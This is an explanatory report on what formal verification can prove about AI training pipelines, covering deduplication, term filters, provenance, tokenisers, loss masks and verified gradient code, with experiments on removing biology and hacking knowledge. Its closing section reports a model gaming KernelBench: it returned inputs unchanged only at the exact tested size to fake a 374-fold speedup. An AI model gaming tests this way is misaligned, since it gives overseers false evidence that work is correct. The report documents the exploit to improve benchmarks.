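# What formally verified training and data pipelines could guarantee for AI safety

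## What it means to prove something about a training pipeline

A training pipeline is everything that turns raw data and code into a trained AI model. It selects and formats the data, does the arithmetic that adjusts the model, divides that arithmetic among many chips, scores the model's attempts at tasks, and saves the result. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers, and having a program check the proof. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack in this way. Most of a training pipeline is also ordinary software, so the same methods apply in principle, and researchers have already proved properties of several of its parts.

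The trained model is a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than code that someone wrote line by line. Its learned behaviour (what it does on inputs, including inputs unlike its training data) depends on those numbers in ways that nobody can work out simply by reading them. Much of the disagreement about verified training is over how far a proof about the training process supports a guarantee about the model's behaviour.

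### From web pages to saved weights

Two recent model families are useful examples because their developers published nearly everything about them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of building a set of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

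The work begins with collecting and filtering text. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that were the wrong length or full of symbols, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the team chose how much of each topic to use by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing them.

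A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a whole number from a fixed list. The list for the larger K2 models has 250,624 entries.

Pretraining uses most of the computing power. The model starts with random parameters, its weights, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss L is high when the true next token got a low probability. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and a training step moves the weights w a little way in the opposite direction:

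w ← w − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Optimisers used in practice also use past gradients. The largest K2 model went through 450,000 such steps, each on about 34 million tokens. No single chip can hold a model of that size, so each stores a slice of the weights and the chips exchange partial results during every step. The K2 team did most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and added up the gradients in 32-bit ones, so rounding is part of the pipeline too.

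Fine-tuning continues in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order of these stages varies. Olmo 3 Think was trained on demonstrations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning. The K2 team instead used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts from its largest model, merged their weights into one model, and finished with demonstrations.

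The pipeline regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The K2 team saved one about every 250 steps. When the loss jumped, the team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases during the largest model's pretraining it went back further, once by 4,217 steps. The published weights therefore come from a run that was restarted many times, with the failed branches discarded.

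### Specifications, tests and proofs

An implementation is the program that runs. A specification states, in a formal language, what the program must do. It commonly consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs in question, and a postcondition, which describes what must then be true of the output. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) also uses preconditions and postconditions for trained models.

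A test runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with what they should be, so it leaves the other inputs unchecked. A proof covers all the inputs, including, as Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025), the strange ones that nobody thought to test. Since there may be infinitely many inputs, such proofs usually rely on induction. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains induction with whole numbers. Each whole number is either zero or the successor of another, so a property that holds for zero and passes from every number to its successor holds for them all. Data in programs have the same structure. A list, for instance, is either empty or a shorter list with one more item in front.

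A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small core program checks each step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples.

An SMT solver works without human guidance. It takes a logical formula about numbers and data structures and decides whether any values make the formula true. To verify a property, the user has the solver search for values that violate it. Suppose a pipeline caps a number x by computing min(x, 1), and the specification is that the result never exceeds 1. The solver checks whether any x gives min(x, 1) > 1. None does, so the specification holds for every x. If the programmer had typed max by mistake, the solver would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 2. On harder formulas, the solver may keep running without returning an answer, and according to the LessWrong essay, the user then gets no indication of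 what is wrong.

That is partly a mathematical limit. Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can settle every question about the behaviour of every program, so each verification method gives something up. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) describes the main families. Deductive verification can express almost anything but needs a user to guide the proof. Model checking gives complete answers about a model of the software, which may differ from the software itself. Abstract interpretation is automatic and never passes a faulty program, but it raises false alarms. Urban illustrates this with a shopping bill, where four prices that total €14.20 come to €16 if each is rounded up to a whole euro. A shopper with €20 can be sure of having enough, while one with €15 gets a false alarm.

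Every proof relies on things it does not check. This trusted base includes the proof checker (which can have bugs), the compiler, the hardware, and the specification.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a developer announces that "our training data contained no duplicates". Depending on the evidence behind the claim, the developer could have achieved any of several things, and listeners may infer one more, so it helps to name each of them.

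1. An algorithm theorem is about a procedure on paper. It concerns mathematical objects such as lists or real numbers, and no computer need ever run the procedure.
2. An implementation proof is about a program. It establishes that this code, under stated assumptions, computes what the algorithm prescribes.
3. Run evidence is about an event. It supports the claim that a particular training run executed that program on particular inputs.
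4. A behavioural claim is about the finished model and what it does.

Removing duplicate documents is a small enough task to take through all four. Its specification requires that no document appear twice in the output and that the output contain the same set of documents as the input. Both requirements are needed, because a program that deletes every document would meet the first, and one that returns its input unchanged would meet the second.

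The algorithm theorem already exists in machine-checked form. Lean's mathematical library has a function `dedup` on lists, and LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.List.Dedup* gives the theorems about it. By `nodup_dedup`, the list dedup(l) has no repeated element, whatever the list l. By `mem_dedup`, a ∈ dedup(l) if and only if a ∈ l. The reasoning is short. For the empty list both clauses are obvious. Suppose they hold for l, and put a document a in front. If a already occurs in l, the function drops the new copy and returns dedup(l), which has no repeats and the right members. If a is new, the function returns a followed by dedup(l). Since dedup(l) has the same members as l, it does not contain a, so no repeat arises, and the members are those of l plus a. By induction, both clauses hold for every list. (Lean's own proof goes by way of a more general filter, but this is the idea.)

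That theorem is about lists in Lean, which nobody uses to clean web data. To deduplicate 38.7 billion documents, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a distributed program in Rust that computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each text and treats documents with equal fingerprints as duplicates. It identified 67% of the pool as duplicates. An implementation proof would have to be about this program and address a problem that doesn't arise in the paper version. There are more possible texts than fingerprints, so two different documents can share one, and the program would then delete a document that wasn't a duplicate. The same-set clause therefore fails as written. The prover could assume that no such collision occurs in the input, weaken the clause to hold with very high probability, or have the program compare the full texts whenever two fingerprints match. The proof would also have to show that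 equal documents end up where the program can compare them, and that a crash halfway through doesn't lose any documents.

In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Mario Carneiro remarked that checking a list for duplicates is algorithmically easier than computing the deduplicated list. One can therefore save work by verifying a small checker instead of a large program, and running the checker on the program's output every time.

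Near-copies are harder because it is unclear what the specification should be. Two articles that differ only in a footer are different documents, so a step that deletes one of them deliberately violates the same-set clause. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses edit distance to narrow down near-duplicates and accepts some false positives for speed and scale. The pipeline in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) compares numerical summaries of meaning and removes documents above a similarity of 0.92. Either method could define a near-copy, but a proof that a pipeline meets one definition would not show that it meets the other. The Olmo team searched for near-copies separately in 32 portions of its data, so two that fell into different portions could both survive. It later added repeats back deliberately, with up to seven copies of the highest-rated pages. The model therefore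 trained on text with repeats, even though "no repeats" was true of an earlier step's output.

Verifying the program completely doesn't establish that the run used it. An engineer may have launched an older version, or pointed the training job at the folder from before the clean-up. An outsider who receives the output can check it for repeats, but needs the input too to check that nothing else went missing. Neither check establishes that training then read this file. For a whole training run, even specifying what counts as the run takes some care. For *K2-Horizon*, the evidence would have to cover the segments between restarts that led to the final weights, and a change of data mixture after 210,000 steps.

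The remaining, behavioural claim is that removing duplicates makes the model memorise less, meaning that it reproduces less of its training text word for word. This is usually why people remove duplicates, and there is good evidence that it works. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a standard dataset, and their models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages ten times less often. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found the same direction of effect in three models of 1.5 billion parameters. It also gives one reason why deduplication is only a partial solution, which is that at that scale it always misses something because "duplicate" has several valid definitions.

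These are measurements, and no amount of proof about the deduplication step would have replaced them. The specification mentions documents and lists. It does not mention weights or outputs. Write D for the original data, A for the training procedure and m for some measure of memorisation. The behavioural claim is then

m(A(dedup(D))) < m(A(D))

and the theorem, the verified program and the evidence about the run all concern what is inside the inner brackets. To get the inequality one needs a further premise about A, namely how gradient descent turns text into behaviour, and nothing about lists supplies it. One can easily imagine the premise failing. A phone number may appear in a hundred documents that are all different, and exact deduplication keeps every one. Training may pass over the same clean file ten times. A large model may retain a striking passage after a single reading.

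The best-known theorems about A concern differential privacy, which bounds how much one record can change the probability of any result of training. They require changes to the training procedure, and their guarantee is narrower than "the model memorises less".

### What safety researchers want from this

Part of the interest in verifying training pipelines is in catching ordinary mistakes. *Plumbline* (2026) sorts 61 training problems by cause, and 32 of them were silent, meaning that the usual training curves showed no sign of them. Tampering is a related worry, because someone who can alter records or code can alter what the model learns. A proof that a stage does only what its specification allows leaves fewer places to hide such a change. Privacy also matters, because training data contain people's records.

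A developer may also promise a regulator or a rival that a training run left out certain data or stayed within a certain limit. Repeating the run to check such a claim is rarely practical. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, at a cost of $2.75 million, and other models are much larger. A repeat might also give a different result because, as Urban notes, training is highly non-deterministic. Evidence that is easy to check and hard to fake would therefore be valuable, but the field has so far put most of its effort elsewhere. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that few verification methods address the entire pipeline, and the data-processing step in particular.

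People disagree about whether proofs about training pipelines bear on the larger dangers. In a LessWrong thread, *is anyone working on formally verified ai toolchains*, the person asking had the modest aim of ruling out a future in which "we solved alignment but we died anyways because of a race condition". (A race condition is a bug whose effect depends on which of two processes finishes first.) One commenter replied that safety properties are claims about the world, which nobody can prove the way they prove claims about mathematical objects, and that proven software still fails because of wrong axioms, underspecified components and hardware faults. Another commenter raised the case of a laboratory that accidentally flips the sign of part of its reward function, so that training rewards the opposite of what anyone wanted. The reply was that formal methods can't help much with that, because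 the sign is part of the specification, and even experienced practitioners sometimes get specifications wrong.

That answer seems right about one version of the accident and too quick about another. If the specification has the correct sign and the code has a stray minus, an implementation proof will fail and expose the error. But the proof will succeed if the specification itself has the wrong sign and the code matches it. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls the first problem a gap between specification and implementation, which proof can close, and the second a gap between world and specification, which it can't. The race condition belongs with the first, at least where the specification covers processes that run side by side. The essay treats verification as one imperfect layer of defence among several and considers trying to prove the AI itself correct a dead end. The speaker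 in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

Another objection in the thread was that verification suits small programs with long development times, and that AI systems don't fit that description. This objection is weaker now, because most of the effort went into writing proofs by hand, and Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would take over that work and make verification mainstream. Jane Street, a trading firm whose representative spent 25 years telling people that it was not interested in formal methods, no longer says so. But automating proofs doesn't make specifications easier to write. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns against using AI systems to replace existing software wholesale with verified versions, because much of what that software is supposed to do can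 be found only in email chains, bug reports and its maintainers' memories, and the people who operate it may not know either.

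## Proofs about data selection, filtering and formatting

According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the hard part of proving anything about a dataset is expressing the property formally. This is easy for properties that a program can check, such as whether a document contains a given string or a record's licence field holds a permitted value. Developers often care about less definite properties, such as whether a document is dangerous or a licence is genuine, and a proof can cover only part of those problems.

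### A filter for listed terms

Suppose a developer has a list B of forbidden terms and wants a filter F that removes every document containing one of them. For every dataset D and document d, the specification is

d ∈ F(D) ⇔ d ∈ D and no term in B occurs in d

The left-to-right direction means that nothing in the output contains a listed term, and the right-to-left direction means that the filter keeps every document without one.

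A simple program searches the documents one by one for every term. The induction over the dataset is as short as the one for deduplication, and most of the proof concerns the search. To find a term of k characters in a document of n characters, the program must try every starting position from 0 to n − k. A loop that stops one position early misses a term only when its only occurrence is at the end of the document. Ordinary tests could easily overlook this bug, but the proof would fail because of it.

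O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 6,178 terms, including "viral assembly", for an experiment in *Deep Ignorance* on removing knowledge related to biological weapons. A verified filter removes the sentence "The drug blocks viral assembly" but keeps the paraphrase "The drug stops new virus particles from putting themselves together". The proof still holds, because the paraphrase contains no listed term and the specification therefore requires the filter to keep it.

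The filter would also keep the capitalized "Viral Assembly" unless the developer first converts all text to lower case and proves the property for the converted text. Each such fix gives a new exact specification, but nobody can list every way to express an idea. Exact exclusion works best for things with a fixed form, such as a leaked password or a particular file.

### Sources, licences and restricted records

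*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines data provenance as a detailed record of where data came from and how it changed before training. With such records, a developer can require that every item r in the training set satisfy

source(r) ∈ S and licence(r) ∈ L

where S and L are the permitted sources and licences. The proof has to follow these labels through every step. If the pipeline splits a document, both halves need the original's labels, and if it joins two documents, the result must respect both licences. Database researchers have a general method for this, which *PAGR* (2026) summarises: they annotate the original facts and carry the annotations through each query. The prototype in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) records provenance for individual records, and developers can query it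 while they are still building the pipeline.

These proofs do not show that a dataset's labels are true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets, including missing and ambiguous metadata. If someone uploads a copyrighted novel and falsely labels it as openly licensed, a verified pipeline will preserve the false label. A cryptographic commitment would tie a developer to one particular dataset, including any false labels in it.

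Another common requirement is that the evaluation set E and the training set T share no examples (E ∩ T = ∅). Otherwise, a model may score well because it has seen the answers. A program can check exactly for shared examples, but it will miss questions that have been translated or reworded. Evaluation data can also influence training without being in T. For example, a team might try several data mixtures and pick the one whose model scores best on E.

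Computer-security researchers have a stricter property for such cases, called non-interference. Let p be the data that may influence an output and r the restricted data. A procedure f satisfies non-interference if

f(p, r) = f(p, r′) for all p, r and r′

so that changing the restricted data alone never changes the output. The property compares two runs, and nobody can establish it by inspecting the output of one.

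Suppose an article appears both in a restricted archive and on the public web. A pipeline removes duplicates first, keeping the archive's copy, then deletes everything from the archive. The output contains no restricted records, so a proof that the pipeline excludes them succeeds. But the public copy is missing only because the archive held the same article, so the archive's contents did affect the output. Deleting the archive's records before removing duplicates fixes the problem.

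Static analysis can find mistakes like this without running the program. The analyser labels each value with the sources that might have influenced it, and raises an alarm if a restricted label reaches the output. In the faulty pipeline, the decision to drop the public copy depended on the archive, so the surviving dataset gets the restricted label. A simple analyser will also flag a harmless program that multiplies a restricted number by zero. Such false alarms may be worth tolerating in data preparation, which Urban describes as fragile and prone to "insidious silent bugs".

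Unlike the other properties, non-interference carries through to the trained model. Suppose the selection step f satisfies it, and the training procedure A has no other access to the restricted data. Then f(p, r) and f(p, r′) are the same dataset, so A(f(p, r)) and A(f(p, r′)) are the same model, whatever A does. (If training involves chance, both datasets give the same probability distribution over models.) This argument needs no premise about gradient descent, whereas the claim that deduplication reduces memorisation does. But it does require that the restricted data not influence training through people either, such as an engineer who reads the restricted files and adjusts the pipeline. The public data may also contain the same facts as the restricted files, in which case the model could still learn them. If the developer wants the model to learn something from the restricted records,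 exact equality is impossible, but differential privacy offers a weaker bound.

### Tokens and the loss

After selection, the pipeline turns text into tokens. Write encode for the step from text to tokens and decode for the way back. The basic requirement is that for every text s,

decode(encode(s)) = s

Decoding a token sequence and re-encoding the text doesn't always return the original sequence. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges frequent pairs into longer tokens. If "a" and "b" have merged into "ab", the encoder writes the text "ab" as one token. The two tokens "a" and "b" also decode to "ab", but encoding that text again gives the single token. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves by hand that, if the basic requirement holds, the encoder can produce a token sequence if and only if decoding and re-encoding returns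 it unchanged.

Such proofs depend on assumptions about the text. The tokeniser in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) switches between two standard ways of storing text as bytes, UTF-8 and UTF-16. It uses separate symbols for each, so the decoder can always tell them apart, and it finishes one stretch of text before starting the next. Every stretch is therefore recovered exactly if the input is well-formed Unicode. If an optional step adds a space at the front, the decoded text keeps it. Encoding and then decoding also succeeded on all 206,448 sentences of a test set in 204 languages. The guarantee covers only sequences that the encoder produced. A model can generate malformed sequences, and the decoder then inserts replacement characters.

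Two tokenisers can both reconstruct a text exactly and still split it differently. *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (2026) gives procedures for deciding questions about token boundaries, using a finite-state machine that checks where they fall. Applied to a tokeniser upgrade from 320 to 352 tokens, the method found a string of length two that the old and new versions split differently. If a developer trains a model with one version and runs it with the other, the model will receive familiar text as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens.

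When developers fine-tune on demonstrations, they often want the model to learn to produce the answers and not the questions. They do this with a loss mask, a number mᵢ for each token xᵢ that is 1 if the token belongs to an answer and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss mask is easy to misalign by one position. A model's output at position i is its prediction for token i + 1, so the program has to shift the mask before applying it. Without the shift, training skips the first token of every answer and includes the first token after it, yet the loss may still fall. An implementation proof would catch the error and would need little more than reasoning about integers, which SMT solvers do well. The specification also has to cover tokens that contain both the end of a question and the start of an answer, since a mask value of 0 or 1 would be wrong for them.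 Encoding the question and answer separately avoids this problem.

The questions can still influence the model when the mask is correct. Every probability in the sum depends on the tokens before it, so changing the question generally changes the gradient, even though its tokens don't count towards the loss.

### Data pipelines that come with proofs

Some recent prototypes cover more than single steps. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) starts from a mistake that occurs in business databases. One table records revenue for each customer, date and sales channel, and another records units sold for each customer, date and product. An engineer joins them on customer and date to calculate total revenue and units sold. If a customer used two channels and bought three products on the same day, the join produces six rows. Each revenue figure then appears three times and each unit count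 twice, so both totals are too high. A test with one channel and one product would miss the error because its totals would be correct.

Karayannidis assigns every table a "grain", which is what a single row stands for, and computes the grain of the result from the operations alone. The checker can therefore reject the faulty join before any data are read. One real pipeline has full proofs in the proof assistants Lean and Agda, but the version in production use relies on lighter checks. Incoming data must still meet the design's assumptions, and the toolchain generates queries to check this. In August 2026, Karayannidis was still measuring how many faults the method prevents in practice.

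The method is for business data, but a language-model pipeline could make the same mistake. If it joins documents to a table that lists several topics per document, each document will appear once for every topic, and the model will train on unintended duplicates.

Karayannidis also proposes that AI agents write the pipelines and deliver a certificate with each one. People would then review the specification and check the certificate without reading the code. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies a similar approach to systems built around language models, and accepts a certificate only if the proof passes Lean's core checker and a further audit succeeds. According to *PAGR*, that work verifies the deterministic computation surrounding a model, which leaves out the model's own judgements.

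Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching machine-readable claims to datasets and models, with rules for what happens to each claim at the next stage. For example, a dataset may carry the claim that it contains no personal data, which is either true or false. After training, the framework replaces this with a claim about how well the model resists memorisation, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The developer has to measure that number, for example by attacking the model to find out which records it trained on. This is a sensible way to stop people from treating a true claim about the data as a claim about the model, but weak attacks can make the model seem more resistant to memorisation than it is.

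### When a classifier makes the decision

Nobody has a formula for "dangerous biology", so developers train classifiers on labelled examples. In the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, the blocklist first picks out documents with at least two listed terms. A classifier then splits each of these into chunks and gives every chunk a score. If s is the scoring function and θ the threshold, the second stage should keep a document exactly when

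s(c) ≤ θ for every chunk c

A proof could show that the program scores every chunk of the document and never keeps one whose score was lost in a crash. The proof would hold for any scoring function s, including one that gives every chunk a score of zero, so it would not show that the classifier works.

The proof would also cover any filter threshold. At 0.0105, the filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the last stage of training, and at 0.5 it removed 2.02%.

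One could try to prove properties of the classifier itself. Urban describes methods for proving that small changes to a neural network's input don't change its prediction. But Dolcetti and colleagues note that the networks in the standard competition benchmarks for such tools have at most a few million parameters. A proof of stability also doesn't show that the classifier's predictions are correct.

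The quality of the judgement therefore has to be measured. In tests, the blocklist alone caught about 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Some of the labels in the second test came from another language model, so they may contain mistakes. More than a third of the documents in each test were unwanted. The share on the open web is surely much smaller, so more of what the blocklist removes there will be harmless. If a million of the 410 million web documents in the experiment were unwanted, a 2% miss rate would still leave 20,000 of them.

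Random sampling can put an upper limit on the share of unwanted documents that a filter misses. If the filter catches all of 3,000 randomly drawn unwanted documents, its true miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the labels are right and that later documents resemble the sample. The second assumption fails if someone rewrites a text to get it past the filter.

### What removing data does to ability

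To test what filtering achieves, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. In one version, they used only the blocklist and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. Such a filter can be specified exactly, so this version gives an idea of what a provable filter could do.

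The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The last column below is an average over four tests of general knowledge and language understanding.

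| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

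The blocklist alone brought the separately rated answers down to chance and lowered general ability by about half a point. Adding the classifier changed the biology scores little, but it kept harmless documents that the blocklist alone would have removed, and general ability was higher. The blocklist, which has an exact specification, therefore did about as well at its main task as the two filters combined. Compiling it still required judgement, because the team had a language model extract the terms from 15,231 papers that experts had already classed as relevant.

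The effect also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training for an attacker who already has the equipment, although good training text may be hard to obtain. But the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may not need to have learned the facts in training.

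Filtering has worked less well against bad tendencies. Other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge that only a few documents contain, while toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. (A model can even pick up some traits from text in which a filter finds no trace of them.)

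Hacking requires some specialised knowledge but also a lot of ordinary programming skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skills. It then tested how well the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The released model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5%, so the released model failed twice the share of tasks.

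The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering reduced the new model's gain over K3 from 57 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

The comparison with the biology experiment is imperfect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, so the model probably retained whatever K3 had learned about attacks. But a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability. Even with a complete proof that the training data contained no cyberattack material, the model could still have solved four out of five hacking tasks.

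The cut may still have served Moonshot's goal of not releasing a model that extended the frontier of hacking ability. On the same test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, above the filtered version of K3.1 Pro and below the unfiltered one.

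## Proofs about gradient code, GPU kernels and rounding error

Once the pipeline has a loss, it needs the gradient, and it gets it by reverse-mode differentiation, or backpropagation. Take a model with a single weight w, which multiplies an input x, and let the loss be the squared distance from the right answer y:

z = wx

L = (z − y)²

With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the forward pass computes z = 6 and then L = 1. The backward pass goes through the two operations in reverse order. The derivative of L with respect to z is 2(z − y) = 2. Because x = 2, z changes twice as fast as w, so the derivative of L with respect to w is 2 × 2 = 4. As a check, raising w to 3.001 raises the loss from 1 to 1.004004, an increase of about four times the change in w.

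A large network works the same way. Each operation receives the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs and uses them to compute the derivatives with respect to its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, the program adds up their contributions. One backward pass gives the derivative for every weight, so reverse mode suits functions with many inputs and few outputs, as *Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation* (2026) notes.

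### What it means for a backward pass to be correct

A layer f turns a list of numbers x into another list f(x). Its Jacobian J(x) is the table of partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Let g be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's backward pass B is correct if

B(x, g) = J(x)ᵀg for all x and g

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For a linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian is W, so the backward pass should return Wᵀg. If a programmer forgets to transpose W, the program will usually crash when W has different numbers of rows and columns. When W is square, it runs and returns a wrong gradient. A proof attempt would fail in both cases.

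By the chain rule, a network's backward pass is correct if each layer's backward pass is correct, so each kind of layer needs only one proof. Together, these proofs show that the code correctly computes the gradient of whatever loss the developer wrote, so they can't rule out a wrong sign in the loss itself.

Some operations have no derivative at certain points. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no derivative at zero because its slope is 0 to the left and 1 to the right. Software assigns a slope at zero anyway, and theorems about ReLU have to exclude that point or treat the assigned slope as a convention.

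### Certigrad

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) were the first to apply machine-checked proof to a machine-learning system. They argued that bugs in such systems are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of model can cause the same symptoms.

Their introductory example is the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this in Lean, the proof gets stuck on the equation

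1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false in general, and whose right-hand side is the correct derivative. The two sides do agree at x = 0, so a test at that point would have passed.

Their system, Certigrad, handles models that make random choices while computing the loss. The main theorem is that its gradients are unbiased, meaning that their average over the random choices equals the gradient of the average loss:

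E[backprop] = ∇E[loss]

The theorem has preconditions, for instance that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. The team wrote a program that proves these preconditions for particular models. While working on the proof, they found preconditions missing from the specification and two bugs in the code that reuses intermediate results.

Certigrad's proofs relied on basic facts about real numbers that were assumed without proof, such as the derivatives of exp and log. A single false assumption can make any statement provable. For example, if x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then 1 = 0/0 = (0 × 0)/0 = 0 × (0/0) = 0 × 1 = 0, and anything follows from 1 = 0. The proofs also didn't cover Eigen, the ordinary numerical library that did the matrix arithmetic, or the use of floating-point numbers in place of the theorem's real numbers.

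The proofs themselves add no run time. Selsam and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, using two CPU cores. The loss fell as fast as it did with Google's TensorFlow, but each pass over the data took 7% longer.

Lean's mathematical library now contains proofs of the differentiation rules that Certigrad had to assume. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) uses them to build a command that returns a function's derivative, a domain where it is valid, and a proof. For log(3/x), the command returns the derivative −1/x and the domain x ≠ 0. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, but it only covers functions of one variable.

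### Gradient proofs in current systems

Tools for verifying neural networks usually analyse an exported copy of the network, and the export can change what the network computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) avoids this by turning a model into a single computation graph inside Lean and using that graph to run, differentiate and verify the model. The graph lists the operations in order, and each operation uses only earlier results, so proofs can use induction along the list. The central theorem is that backpropagation on any such graph computes the vector-Jacobian product J(x)ᵀg, provided each operation's own derivative rule is correct.

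Lean treats a tensor's dimensions as part of its type, so it rejects a network whose layers have dimensions that don't match. The translation from program to graph has been proved correct only for a restricted class of programs. The paper's derivative proofs cover convolution, softmax and basic attention, among others, but not the masked blocks of GPT-style models, in which each token may draw only on earlier ones.

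According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, nearly every operation in its table now has a gradient proved correct over the real numbers. On a GPU, however, an external library called LibTorch computes both the values and each operation's local gradients. The theorems therefore describe what LibTorch should compute, and tests provide the evidence that it does. TorchLean can also import an existing PyTorch model and check the resulting graph, but this does not prove that the graph matches the original Python program.

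*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book with accompanying code, extends the chain of proof closer to the GPU. It proves the correctness of gradients for convolution, layer normalisation, self-attention and other layers, and for whole networks built from them. An April 2026 version relied on 30 axioms, about 11 of which assumed that an entire layer had a correct backward pass. The project has since replaced all 30 with proofs that use only Lean's three standard axioms.

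The GPU can't run the Lean definitions directly, so a code generator has to produce a program for it. An ordinary generator could start from a proved formula and still transpose the wrong matrix. The Lean project first represents the backward pass as a data structure, for instance "multiply by this matrix, then set these entries to zero". One function interprets the structure as mathematics, and a "bridge theorem" proves that the result equals the true derivative. Another function prints the same structure as a program, one instruction per operation.

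The project proves that the structure matches the derivative, and the printed program follows the structure by construction. The project tests but does not prove that the printed instructions have the intended meaning and that the compiler translates them correctly. On a GPU, the results agreed with an independent calculation to about one part in a million.

The exact statement of such a theorem matters because it can be true by definition. For ReLU, the project defines the reference backward pass as the true derivative, so the theorem that the two agree is trivial. The bridge theorem is more informative because it shows that the formula in the GPU program matches that derivative whenever no input is exactly zero. To guard against trivial theorems, TorchLean does not register a certificate that states only that the backward pass equals itself.

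### Why tests of GPU kernels failed

A GPU kernel is a short program that thousands of threads run at the same time on different pieces of data. Fast kernels are hard to write, and developers increasingly use AI models to write them. *KernelBench* (2025) is a standard benchmark of 250 tasks in which a model is given a PyTorch program and must write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. The benchmark checks the kernel by comparing its outputs with the original program's on random inputs.

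The random test inputs all lay between 0 and 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 exploited this when asked for a ReLU kernel. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the model's code returned its input untouched and appeared 374 times faster than PyTorch. The code did this only for inputs of the exact size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216. It ran a genuine ReLU kernel for any other size, so testing more sizes would not have exposed the trick.

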